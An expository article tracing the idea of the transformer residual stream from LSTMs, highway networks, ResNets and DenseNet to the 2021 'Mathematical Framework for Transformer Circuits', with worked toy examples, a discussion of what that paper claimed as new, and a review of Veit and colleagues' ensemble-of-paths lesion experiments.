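# The residual stream as a communication channel: what the idea took from earlier work and what was new

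## What is a residual stream, and where did the additive path come from?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece of the text, and each layer adds something to that vector. The residual stream is this running vector. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and proposed thinking of it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

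The additive path is much older than the name "residual stream". It appeared in image networks in 2015 and 2016 and, before that, in a recurrent network in 1997. Its main purpose was to make long chains of computation trainable.

### The parts in order

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which had two halves, an encoder and a decoder, because it was built for translation. Most modern language models keep only the decoder, which works through a text from left to right, predicting each next token.

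The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors had 512 numbers in the 2017 base model and can have tens of thousands in today's large models. The 2017 model also added a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The residual blocks come next, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 of these blocks.

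An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information from some positions to others. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. For each position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, scales the results, and applies softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a last matrix brings the average back to full width. Vaswani and colleagues described this last step as joining the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding the outputs, so the heads within a layer add to the stream just as the layers do.

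An MLP layer works on each position separately. Its formula in 2017 was

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, one for each neuron. ReLU, the function max(0, ·), sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to 512 numbers. Later models often use a smoother function instead of ReLU.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

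LayerNorm(v) = γ(v − μ)/σ + β.

At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. The next layer therefore receives x + layer(x), whereas in a plain network it would receive only layer(x).

### A two-layer example

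This example uses a toy transformer whose vectors have three numbers, with one attention layer of a single head, one MLP layer of a single neuron, and no normalisation. The text so far has two tokens, with embeddings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the model must predict the third.

The head's matrices take the first number of a vector and place it in the third slot. Suppose that at the second position the head puts weight 0.75 on the first token and 0.25 on the second. Its output there is 0.75 × (0, 0, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1.5). The neuron's input weights add the second and third numbers of the vector, and its bias subtracts 2, which gives 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The ReLU doesn't change this value because it is positive. With output weights (2, 0, −1), the MLP layer adds 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (1, 0, −0.5).

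| Step | Vector added | Residual stream at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Attention layer | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 1, 1.5) |
| MLP layer | (1, 0, −0.5) | (1, 1, 1) |

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with unembedding rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). Their scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives the first word a probability of about 73 per cent. The final vector is a sum, so each score is also a sum. The first word's score of 3 is 0 from the embedding plus 1.5 from the head plus 1.5 from the MLP layer.

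Those shares are not independent, because later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. Without the head, the neuron receives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, the ReLU returns zero, and the MLP layer adds nothing. The score drops from 3 to 0, although the head's own share was only 1.5. In every additive network described below, the sum is likewise exact but the later terms depend on the earlier ones.

### From memory cells to shortcuts

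*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed a problem in training recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The S-shaped function common at the time has a slope of at most 0.25. With a weight of 1, ten steps therefore shrink the signal to a millionth of its size or less, and the network learns almost nothing about events that far back.

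Their remedy was to demand that the factor be exactly 1. This forces the unit to be linear, with a connection to itself of fixed weight 1.0, and the result is the memory cell of the LSTM (the usual abbreviation of the paper's title):

s(t) = s(t−1) + y_in(t) · g(net(t)).

Here s is the cell's internal state, which starts at zero, g(net) is the squashed new input, and y_in is the activation of a gate that admits the input or holds it back. The state at any moment is therefore the sum of all the gated inputs so far. This clearly resembles the residual stream, with time steps in place of layers.

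Sun and colleagues had already tried adding new input to an old activation in 1993. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that the input tends to disturb what the unit has stored, so they used an input gate to protect the cell and an output gate to protect the rest of the network from the cell. In explaining the gates, they wrote of controlling "write operations" through the input weights and "read operations" through the output weights. The language of reading from and writing to an additive store was therefore in print by 1997, though it described a single cell over time.

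Eighteen years later Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the gate over from time to depth, a debt that the 2021 paper acknowledges. An ordinary layer computes y = H(x). A highway layer computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)),

where the transform gate T(x) = σ(W_T x + b_T) gives a number between 0 and 1 for each unit (σ here is the S-shaped logistic function, not a standard deviation). If x is 2, H(x) is 5 and the gate stands at 0.1, the output is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, mostly a copy of the input. The authors started training with a negative bias b_T, so that the network began by copying. On images of handwritten digits, plain networks got much harder to train as they grew from 10 layers to 100, while highway networks did not suffer at all. Inside trained 50-layer networks, most outputs stayed constant over many layers.

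Information can survive along this path, but the path is not yet a running sum, because each layer multiplies what came before by 1 − T. If T were 0.1 in each of 50 layers, about half a per cent of the original input would remain. The trained gates were highly selective, so the loss was smaller for most units on most inputs. Still, the amount of an early layer's output that reached a late layer depended on every gate in between.

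He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, did away with the gates. Their starting point was an odd fact about image classifiers, which they called the degradation problem. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one on the ImageNet benchmark, 28.54 against 27.94 per cent, and its error was higher on the training images as well, so overfitting could not be the reason. Yet the deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its layers and letting the extra layers pass their input on untouched. Training evidently failed to find that solution. He and colleagues made it easy to find. If the layers ought to compute some function H(x), let them learn only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and let a skip connection restore the rest:

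y = F(x) + x.

The layers now only need to output zero to pass the input on. This change added no parameters and reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03 per cent, lower than the 18-layer version's. Networks with this design are called residual networks, or ResNets, and the "residual" in "residual stream" comes from them.

A year later, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) made clear how close the two designs are. Their paper, *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, is mainly about why such networks still work after a layer is deleted, but it also shows that setting F(x) = T(x)[H(x) − x] turns the ResNet equation into the highway equation. Mathematically, they add, both are simplified LSTMs unrolled over depth instead of time.

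But the ResNet of 2015 applied a ReLU after each addition, so its blocks still did not pass on a plain sum. If the sum came to (2, −1), the next block received (2, 0), and the −1 was lost.

### The running sum of 2016

The same Microsoft team removed this obstacle the following spring. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, began from a general form of the block. Let x_l be the input to block l, h whatever the shortcut does to it, F the block's own layers, and f whatever the network does after the addition:

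y_l = h(x_l) + F(x_l)
x_(l+1) = f(y_l).

Now suppose that both h and f do nothing, that is, each returns its input unchanged. Then x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l). The next block gives x_(l+2) = x_(l+1) + F(x_(l+1)), and putting the first equation into the second gives x_(l+2) = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)). Continue to any later block L:

**x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + … + F(x_(L−1)),**

or, in short, x_L = x_l + Σ F(x_i), with i running from l to L − 1. (Each block has its own weights, which this notation leaves out.) Any late state is any earlier state plus every contribution in between. Start from l = 0, and the state is the network's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, which is how Elhage and colleagues define the residual stream five years later. He and colleagues themselves set the formula against a plain network, where (non-linearities aside) the late state is a long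 product of matrices applied to the input.

They used the formula to analyze training. Differentiating it splits the error signal that reaches block l into two terms, one that passes through the weights and one that arrives directly, multiplied by 1. Any change to the shortcut disrupts the second term. If each block scales its shortcut input by a factor λ, the direct signal is multiplied by the product of all the λs. With λ = 0.5 across the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, that product is less than 10⁻¹⁶.

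The experiments support this, at least for image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the 110-layer ResNet with unmodified shortcuts had an error of 6.61 per cent. Halving both the shortcut and the block's output raised the error to 12.35 per cent, a learned linear map on the shortcut raised it to 12.22, and highway-style gates raised it to 8.70 at their best setting. Some of these versions, such as the learned map, could have reproduced the plain shortcut, yet they did worse even on the training data. The problem must therefore lie in optimisation rather than in what the network can represent.

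As for f, in the 2015 design it was the ReLU that followed the addition. He and colleagues took it off the main path and rearranged the block so that normalisation and ReLU come before each weight layer instead of after it:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F(f̂(x_l)).

The function f̂ now affects only the copy that enters the block, and the shortcut stays clean. The error fell to 6.37 per cent, and a network of 1,001 layers trained to 4.62. They also tried the opposite and normalised after the addition, which raised the 110-layer network's error to 8.17. (The method was batch normalisation, which takes its statistics from a batch of examples and not from a single vector.)

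Image networks change the size of their representation at a few points. A skip connection can't be a pure copy there, so the sum holds exactly only between blocks of equal size. Transformers don't have this limitation because Vaswani and colleagues gave the embeddings and every layer's output the same width, citing the skip connections as the reason.

### DenseNet's global state

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote of signals that travel directly from any block to any other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) came closer to the vocabulary of 2021 in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. Their architecture, DenseNet, gives each layer the outputs of all the layers before it. To introduce it, they write that feed-forward networks in general can be viewed as algorithms with a state, in which each layer "reads the state from its preceding layer and writes to the subsequent layer". Each layer therefore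 has to pass on whatever later layers will need. They say ResNets make this preservation explicit.

"Densely Connected Convolutional Networks" makes a stronger claim about DenseNet itself. It describes the network's feature maps (the grids of numbers that an image network's layers produce) as the "global state of the network", to which each layer adds a few maps of its own. This state, "once written, can be accessed from everywhere within the network". The paper first appeared in August 2016 and was later revised, so the exact wording may be slightly more recent, but it is still years older than the Anthropic paper. It already contains the ideas of layers that read and write and of a shared state open to all later layers.

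The mechanism differs, however. DenseNet never adds. It places the outputs side by side:

x_l = H_l([x_0, x_1, …, x_(l−1)]).

If the input has k₀ feature maps and each layer contributes k, then layer l receives k₀ + k(l − 1) maps. With 16 maps at the start and 12 per layer, the tenth layer receives 124. Huang and colleagues chose concatenation because they suspected that summation "may impede the information flow in the network".

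The toy transformer's three contributions were (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1.5) and (1, 0, −0.5). DenseNet would keep all nine numbers, so a later layer could tell where each one came from. The transformer keeps only the sum, (1, 1, 1), from which the parts cannot be recovered. In the third slot, the MLP layer has cancelled some of what the head wrote, which is impossible when each layer's output is stored separately. A linear reader of a concatenated state can apply different weights W_i to each earlier output x_i and obtain Σ W_i x_i. A linear reader of a sum must apply the same W to all of them, so layers can send separate messages only if they use separate directions in the shared vector. The question of how layers divide up a space of fixed size did not arise for DenseNet, because its space grew with every layer.

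### Normalising before or after the addition

The 2017 transformer took the skip connection from ResNets but applied layer normalisation after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. Each layer's output was LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where "sublayer" means an attention or an MLP layer. Because the skip path also passes through the normalisation, the result is not a plain running sum of the sublayers' outputs.

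In the toy example, the stream after the attention layer was (0, 1, 1.5), with mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.62. Normalising it gives the next layer (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07). The embedding's 1 in the second slot has become 0.27, and the size of that change depends on what the head added in the third. Later layers normalise the stream again. One can still unroll the equations into a sum, but each contribution is divided by every standard deviation between it and the output. The 2017 encoder has six layers with two sublayers each, so the embedding goes through twelve such divisions. Their factors multiply together like the λs from 2016, except that they vary with the input text.

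Later models moved the normalisation inside the block, an arrangement known as pre-norm:

x_(l+1) = x_l + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x_l)),

with one extra normalisation before the unembedding. This is He and colleagues' rearranged block of 2016 with layer normalisation in the place of f̂. Their running-sum formula therefore holds exactly, from the embedding up to that final normalisation.

The reason for adopting pre-norm was again to make training easier. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that in a freshly initialised post-norm transformer the error signals near the output are large, which makes training unstable unless it begins with a warm-up, a period of very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) without a warm-up and about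 34 with one. Pre-norm models trained well without a warm-up. However, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), post-norm models usually perform better if their training converges. The clean sum that interpretability researchers rely on was a by-product of fixing unstable training, and post-norm models such as BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, lack it.

### Linear reading and writing

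A pre-norm transformer has the same kind of running sum as the 2016 ResNet. Elhage and colleagues nonetheless call the transformer's linear stream very unusual among neural networks, and they remark that even ResNets have non-linear functions on the stream or apply them whenever a layer accesses it. The first description fits the 2015 ResNet, which applies a ReLU to the stream itself. The second fits the 2016 design, which has no non-linear function on the stream, but in which each block normalises its input and applies a ReLU to it before any weights.

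A transformer layer first applies matrices to the residual stream, so its queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are all linear functions of the stream, normalisation aside. The non-linear steps (the softmax in a head, the ReLU or its successor in a neuron) come next, and another matrix then produces the output. Because the first step is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each earlier layer contributed to what a layer reads. If the stream holds a + b, a matrix W returns Wa + Wb. A ReLU's output can't be divided this way. For a = 1 and b = −1, it returns 0 for the sum, but 1 and 0 for the parts, which add up to 1.

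The remaining step is normalisation. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned scale and offset can merge into the matrix that follows, but dividing by the standard deviation is not linear. Doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged, whereas a linear function would double it. As a result, whatever one layer writes, in any direction, slightly changes the scale at which later layers read everything else. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable scaling and leave layer normalisation out of their main analysis.

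Later work gives some evidence on how much they left out. In *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning (a further round of training) to remove every layer normalisation from GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. A later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that this raised cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, by only 0.03 for the largest model, GPT-2 XL. So a language model can work almost as well when its layers read the stream strictly linearly. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result does not settle how much the original GPT-2 used the division in layer normalisation.

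## What does the communication-channel framing claim, and what did its authors call new?

The running sum was more than five years old when Elhage and colleagues published their paper in December 2021. They added an account of what it does inside a trained transformer. They regard the stream as a communication channel partly because it "doesn't do any processing itself". The framing consists of six claims, which differ in age and kind of support.

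| Claim | Support in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|
| The stream is a sum and does no processing | The architecture |
| The model expands into a sum of paths | Algebra |
| Virtual weights link any two layers | Algebra |
| The stream has no privileged basis | Algebra |
| Different messages use different subspaces | A count of dimensions, which shows that they can |
| Dimensions are scarce memory, which some components clear | A count of dimensions, and hints from trained weights |

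If we ignore normalisation, the claims about the sum, the paths, the virtual weights and the basis hold for any weights, even random ones. The claims about subspaces and memory are about what training produces, so they could hold for some models and not others.

### Sums, paths and virtual weights

Researchers had usually called the vectors inside a transformer "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly to stress that layers add to it. They also believed that subspaces of the vector at one token are often reserved for information about other tokens, which the word "embedding" does not suggest.

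Path expansion means multiplying out the layers. If layers a and b each add their output to their input, together they compute (1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba. Each term corresponds to one route through the model, and the 1 is the route that skips both layers.

A virtual weight is the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, W_I²W_O¹ (the superscripts number the layers). In the toy transformer above, the head writes its result with the weights (0, 0, 1) and the neuron reads with (0, 1, 1). The product is 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the neuron receives the head's full 1.5. If the neuron read with (0, 1, 0), the product would be zero and nothing the head wrote would reach it directly. The calculation is the same whether the layers are adjacent or forty apart, because the stream carries the written vector forward unchanged.

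In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt disputes how much this linearity matters. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, a much later state will not simply be the old state plus v, because every layer in between now reads a different input and responds to it non-linearly. In the toy model, for example, removing a head that contributed 1.5 to a score lowered the score by 3. Hewitt adds that even a network without skip connections is "linear" in its layers' outputs in a trivial sense, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others.

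Hewitt is right that the sum alone doesn't predict the effect of an intervention. A virtual weight gives the strength of a direct connection, but an intervention also has indirect effects. Elhage and colleagues accept much of this, since they write that they cannot carry the linear treatment through the non-linear function in an MLP layer. Hewitt also objects that layers do not write linearly, but this depends on the design. He normalises each layer's output, whereas the pre-norm transformer normalises the input and writes a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors.

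### The rotation argument

A basis is privileged if the architecture makes features more likely to align with its axes. The neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

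The proof is short. Let R be a rotation matrix. Its transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so RᵀR is the identity. Replace every matrix W_O that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, with RW_O, and every matrix W_I that reads from it with W_IRᵀ. The stream now holds Rx where it used to hold x. A layer that reads it computes

W_IRᵀ · Rx = W_Ix,

which is what it computed before. Every query, key, value, neuron input and final score stays the same.

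In the toy model, the stream after the attention layer was (0, 1, 1.5), and the neuron's weights (0, 1, 1) gave 2.5 before the bias. If we rotate the second and third axes by 45 degrees, the stream becomes (0, −0.35, 1.77) and the weights become (0, 0, 1.41), but their product is still 2.5, apart from rounding. The neuron reads two slots in the old coordinates and one in the new, so the number of slots it reads depends on the choice of coordinates.

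Applying a ReLU to the stream would break the argument. The ReLU leaves (0, 1, 1.5) unchanged, but it sets the −0.35 in the rotated vector to zero, and rotating back then gives (0, 1.25, 1.25) instead of the original vector. So the argument fails for the ResNets of both 2015 and 2016.

Layer normalisation's learned scale treats each coordinate separately, and its mean subtraction removes the component along one fixed direction, but both can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The division that remains depends only on the length of the centred vector, which a rotation does not change.

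A few months later, Elhage (2022) explained the idea for programmers in *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on his blog Made of Bugs. He describes the stream as an "opaque data structure" with two operations. A layer can query it by taking a dot product with some vector, or update it by adding a vector. No operation returns "the seventh number", and he advises against expecting that number to mean anything.

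The argument applies only to what a model with given weights computes, and training could still favour some axes over others. Elhage and Olah returned to privileged bases in a 2023 paper with Lasenby. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) cites that paper as a foundation for its study of the stream.

### Room for messages, and a shortage of it

If single coordinates don't carry messages, directions must carry them. Elhage and colleagues propose that layers send different information to different layers by storing it in different subspaces. Heads are well suited to this because each works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. GPT-3's stream has 12,288 dimensions and its heads have 128, so one head can write to about one per cent of the stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. Separate channels are therefore possible, but only measurements on trained models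 can show whether they exist.

Subspaces limit what an MLP layer can read much less than what an attention head can read. Hewitt notes that a layer ignores anything outside the directions its input matrix covers, but that this excludes nothing if the matrix covers every direction. An MLP layer's input matrix can do so because the layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

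Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as memory because whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. In the large models they examined, the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix mostly used a small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest for the layers in between. Those layers have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer with four MLP neurons per dimension in each layer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, for a total of 100 neurons per dimension, and another 100 per dimension can read from it in later layers. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the messages must share space in superposition, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

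If memory is scarce, a network would benefit from erasing old entries, and Elhage and colleagues report "hints" of this. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. A neuron that reads with (0, 0, 1) and writes with (0, 0, −1) would read the head's 1.5 in the third slot, add −1.5, and leave zero. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices (the product of the weights a head uses to read and write the information it moves) with large negative eigenvalues, so they read certain directions and write them back with the opposite sign. Elhage and colleagues don't count these components, and they allow that some may delete information only under certain conditions, which would make the deletion part of a computation rather than just a way to free memory.

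### What the authors said about novelty

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes "conceptualizing the operation of transformers in a new but mathematically equivalent way", which sounds like a claim to originality. But its authors also write that they "don't intend to claim that any of these points are necessarily novel" when introducing their conceptual points, and say that many of them appear, openly or implicitly, in other papers. They say the same about the mathematics in their discussion of related work. Where they knew of no earlier paper, they assumed that some researchers who think hard about transformers had noticed the same thing. They see their contribution as applying this way of thinking to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

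"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" traces the additive path to ResNets and to highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. It credits Dong and colleagues for path expansion, since they had derived the same structure while studying what transformers can express. It also cites work by Shazeer and colleagues that contains another form of its notation for attention heads.

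"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also credits the blogger nostalgebraist, whose logit lens applies a model's final output matrix to intermediate states of the stream. The paper says the logit lens uses the same linear structure, but concludes that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Although the paper made the residual stream famous among interpretability researchers, it mostly avoids studying the stream directly. The stream is a sum of many components' outputs, and the paper instead multiplies out the weights of those components.

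All these credits concern the architecture or the algebra. The authors name no predecessor in their text for subspaces, bandwidth or memory clearing, but their contribution statement partly explains where the ideas came from. According to the statement, Nelson Elhage found evidence of neurons performing memory management, which informed the framing of the stream as a communication channel. The framework as a whole grew out of about a year of conversations and experiments by Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. The authors describe these four contributions as impossible to disentangle, but credit Olah with the foundational ideas. The channel framing was therefore partly informed by observations of trained neurons, although the models analysed in the paper have no MLP layers.

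In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda gave Olah, Elhage and Olsson most of the credit for the paper. He took credit for the names Q-, K- and V-composition, which describe the ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. He also conceded that writing out every path leads to a "godawful combinatorial explosion". He valued the paper for working out what a transformer is as a mathematical object and which of its parts can sensibly be treated as units. In his blog post, Elhage attributes his way of seeing the model to his background in software engineering. That background is a plausible source of the terms "memory" and "bandwidth", though he doesn't say so.

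Others have been less careful about credit. According to a course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, the 2021 paper "introduced the idea of the residual stream".

Elhage and colleagues do not mention three older bodies of work in their paper's prose. In 2016, Veit and colleagues interpreted residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths, and Greff and colleagues interpreted them as repeatedly refining one estimate. The third body of work is on blackboard systems, classical AI programs in which specialist modules cooperate only through a shared data store. The paper does, however, call a one-layer transformer an "ensemble" of simpler predictors and describe the stream as "iteratively refined".

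This omission is weak evidence that a work had no influence. The paper marks its citations with numbers, so its bibliography can include a work that the prose never names. Authors can also leave out a work they have read, or pick up its ideas second-hand from a blog post or a conversation. Resemblance is equally weak evidence of borrowing, since people who study the same formula, x + F(x), are likely to notice the same things.

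### Earlier uses of the name

The words "residual stream" were themselves in print by March 2016, in a paper on image networks. Targ, Almeida and Lyman (2016), in *Resnet in Resnet*, split each layer into two parallel streams. Their residual stream r has skip connections and their transient stream t has none:

r_(l+1) = σ(conv(r_l) + conv(t_l) + r_l)
t_(l+1) = σ(conv(r_l) + conv(t_l)).

Each "conv" has its own learned weights, and σ stands for batch normalisation followed by a ReLU. Because σ is applied after the addition, their residual stream is not a plain running sum, and it has a privileged basis.

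Targ and colleagues added the transient stream for a reason close to the later concern with memory. A ResNet, they argued, accumulates features from all its earlier layers, including ones that later layers no longer need. ResNets were designed on the assumption that it is hard for layers to learn to copy their input. If so, it should also be hard for them to learn the exact negative of a copy, which is what removing information requires. In the transient stream, old information disappears unless a layer keeps it. An 18-layer version of their network reached 94.99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.95 for a comparable ResNet. Targ and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing the architecture, whereas Elhage and colleagues suspected that trained transformers had learned to clear unneeded information themselves.

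The second use, from November 2016, is closer in meaning. Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016), in *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes*, wanted to label every pixel of a street photograph. Networks usually shrink the image as they go, which helps them recognise objects but blurs the objects' edges. The authors therefore ran two streams side by side. The pooling stream y shrinks the image and enlarges it again, while the residual stream z stays at full resolution and changes only by addition:

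z_n = z_(n−1) + H(y_(n−1), z_(n−1)).

Unrolling this gives He and colleagues' running sum. Pohlen and colleagues also write that the stream "carries information" and lets low-level features travel easily through the network. Their work therefore already contains the name, the sum and the idea of carrying information. But the pooling stream gives their layers a second channel besides the residual stream, and their purpose was to build a better network rather than explain an existing one.

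Elhage and colleagues introduce the term "residual stream" with the words "what we call" and cite no source for it. They may well have coined it independently of earlier uses, since "residual" was already the standard word for such networks. Researchers have since applied the term to image networks again, this time with its newer meaning. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) proposes looking for common patterns in how vision and language models update features in their residual streams.

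### Three senses of "new"

The history of the name shows why "was it new?" has no single answer. A claim can be new in the sense that nobody had stated it before. The claim that the state is a sum was not new in this sense, because He and colleagues had published it as a formula in 2016.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) claim novelty for their use of an existing formula. Kaiming He and colleagues had used it to explain why very deep networks train well, and Elhage and colleagues used the same sum to trace what trained weights compute. Refuting their claim would require an earlier work that used the equation for the same purpose.

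Finally, people can reach an idea without documented influence from those who had it earlier. This is a weaker claim than independent discovery, which would require positive evidence of how they reached the idea. The memory claim comes closest to having such evidence. Targ and colleagues had written about removing old information in 2016, but no known document connects them with Anthropic. The contribution statement suggests that the claim came from Elhage's own findings about neurons.

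## Do residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow paths?

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) rewrote a residual network as a collection of paths five years before the Anthropic paper. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, they called this the unraveled view. They also claimed that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, and that only the short paths matter in training. The rewriting is simple algebra. The ensemble claim rests largely on lesion tests, in which researchers delete or reorder parts of a trained network and measure how much its performance drops. Most of these tests can be interpreted in more than one way.

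### Eight paths through three blocks

Let y₀ be the input to the first block and f_i the layers of block i, so that y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)). For three blocks, substituting each line into the next gives

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)
= [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))
= [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

At each block of a residual network, the data can go through the layers or around them. Each block therefore doubles the number of paths, and a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ. Each path can be labeled with a string of n zeros and ones, so 101 is the path that goes through blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. A plain three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), which has only one path.

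The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to choose k blocks out of n, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution. A network with three blocks has one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. The network that Veit and colleagues studied most closely has 110 layers in 54 blocks, and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. Only one path goes through all 54 blocks, and more than 95 per cent go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

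### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained this network normally and altered it only afterwards. To delete a block, they removed its layers and kept its skip connection, so that y_i = y_(i−1). Half of all paths avoid any given block, so those paths remain after the deletion. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, an image network without skip connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them.

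On CIFAR-10, deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, whose deletion reduced accuracy modestly. A 200-layer ResNet gave similar results on ImageNet.

One can explain this contrast without paths. A ResNet block only adds to its input, so deleting it removes one term from what the next block usually receives. A VGG layer replaces its input, so deleting it gives the next layer a kind of vector it never received in training.

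Deleting several blocks at random raised the error smoothly. Veit and colleagues took this as a sign of an ensemble, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses models. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths remain, or about one in a thousand. (The paper gives a millionth, apparently an arithmetic error.) Veit and colleagues call the loss in performance at that point slight, but the error was around 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for the intact network. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely.

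They explain this pattern by the lengths of the surviving paths. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n−d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths through x blocks intact. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, 34 per cent of the paths through 5 blocks survive, 1.5 per cent of those through 17, and 0.04 per cent of those through 27. If the network depends mostly on short paths, it should tolerate a few deletions and fail after many.

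Finally, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of the same size. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder, which they measured by Kendall's tau, a correlation between the old order and the new one. This result surprised them more, because shuffling puts late transformations before early ones and creates paths that did not exist during training.

### Which paths carry the training signal

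For the error signal that trains the network, the division into paths is exact. The slope of block i is 1 + f_i′, and by the chain rule the slope of three blocks together is

(1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′ + f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′ + f₃′f₂′f₁′,

with one term for each of the eight paths. (In a real network the slopes are matrices, so the order of multiplication matters.)

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of each length. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. To isolate a path of length k in the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through the layers of those blocks and only through the skip connections of the others. They did this 1,000 times for each k and recorded the size of the gradient at the input, which shrank roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied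 the average size for each k by the number of paths of that length to get the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that each block's layers pass on a quarter of the signal. Paths through 27 of the 54 blocks are the most common, but each carries only 4⁻²⁷ of the signal. The number of paths through k blocks times the signal each carries, C(54, k)/4ᵏ, is largest at about k = 11, and almost all of the total comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. In the real measurements, nearly all of the gradient similarly came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

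Signals from different paths can point in different directions and partly cancel, so multiplying their average size by the number of paths can overstate their combined effect. The measurement also covers only a network that had finished training. Veit and colleagues therefore trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random, active in each batch, which centres path lengths on 11.5. This network's error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for one trained with all blocks active, and the difference was not statistically significant.

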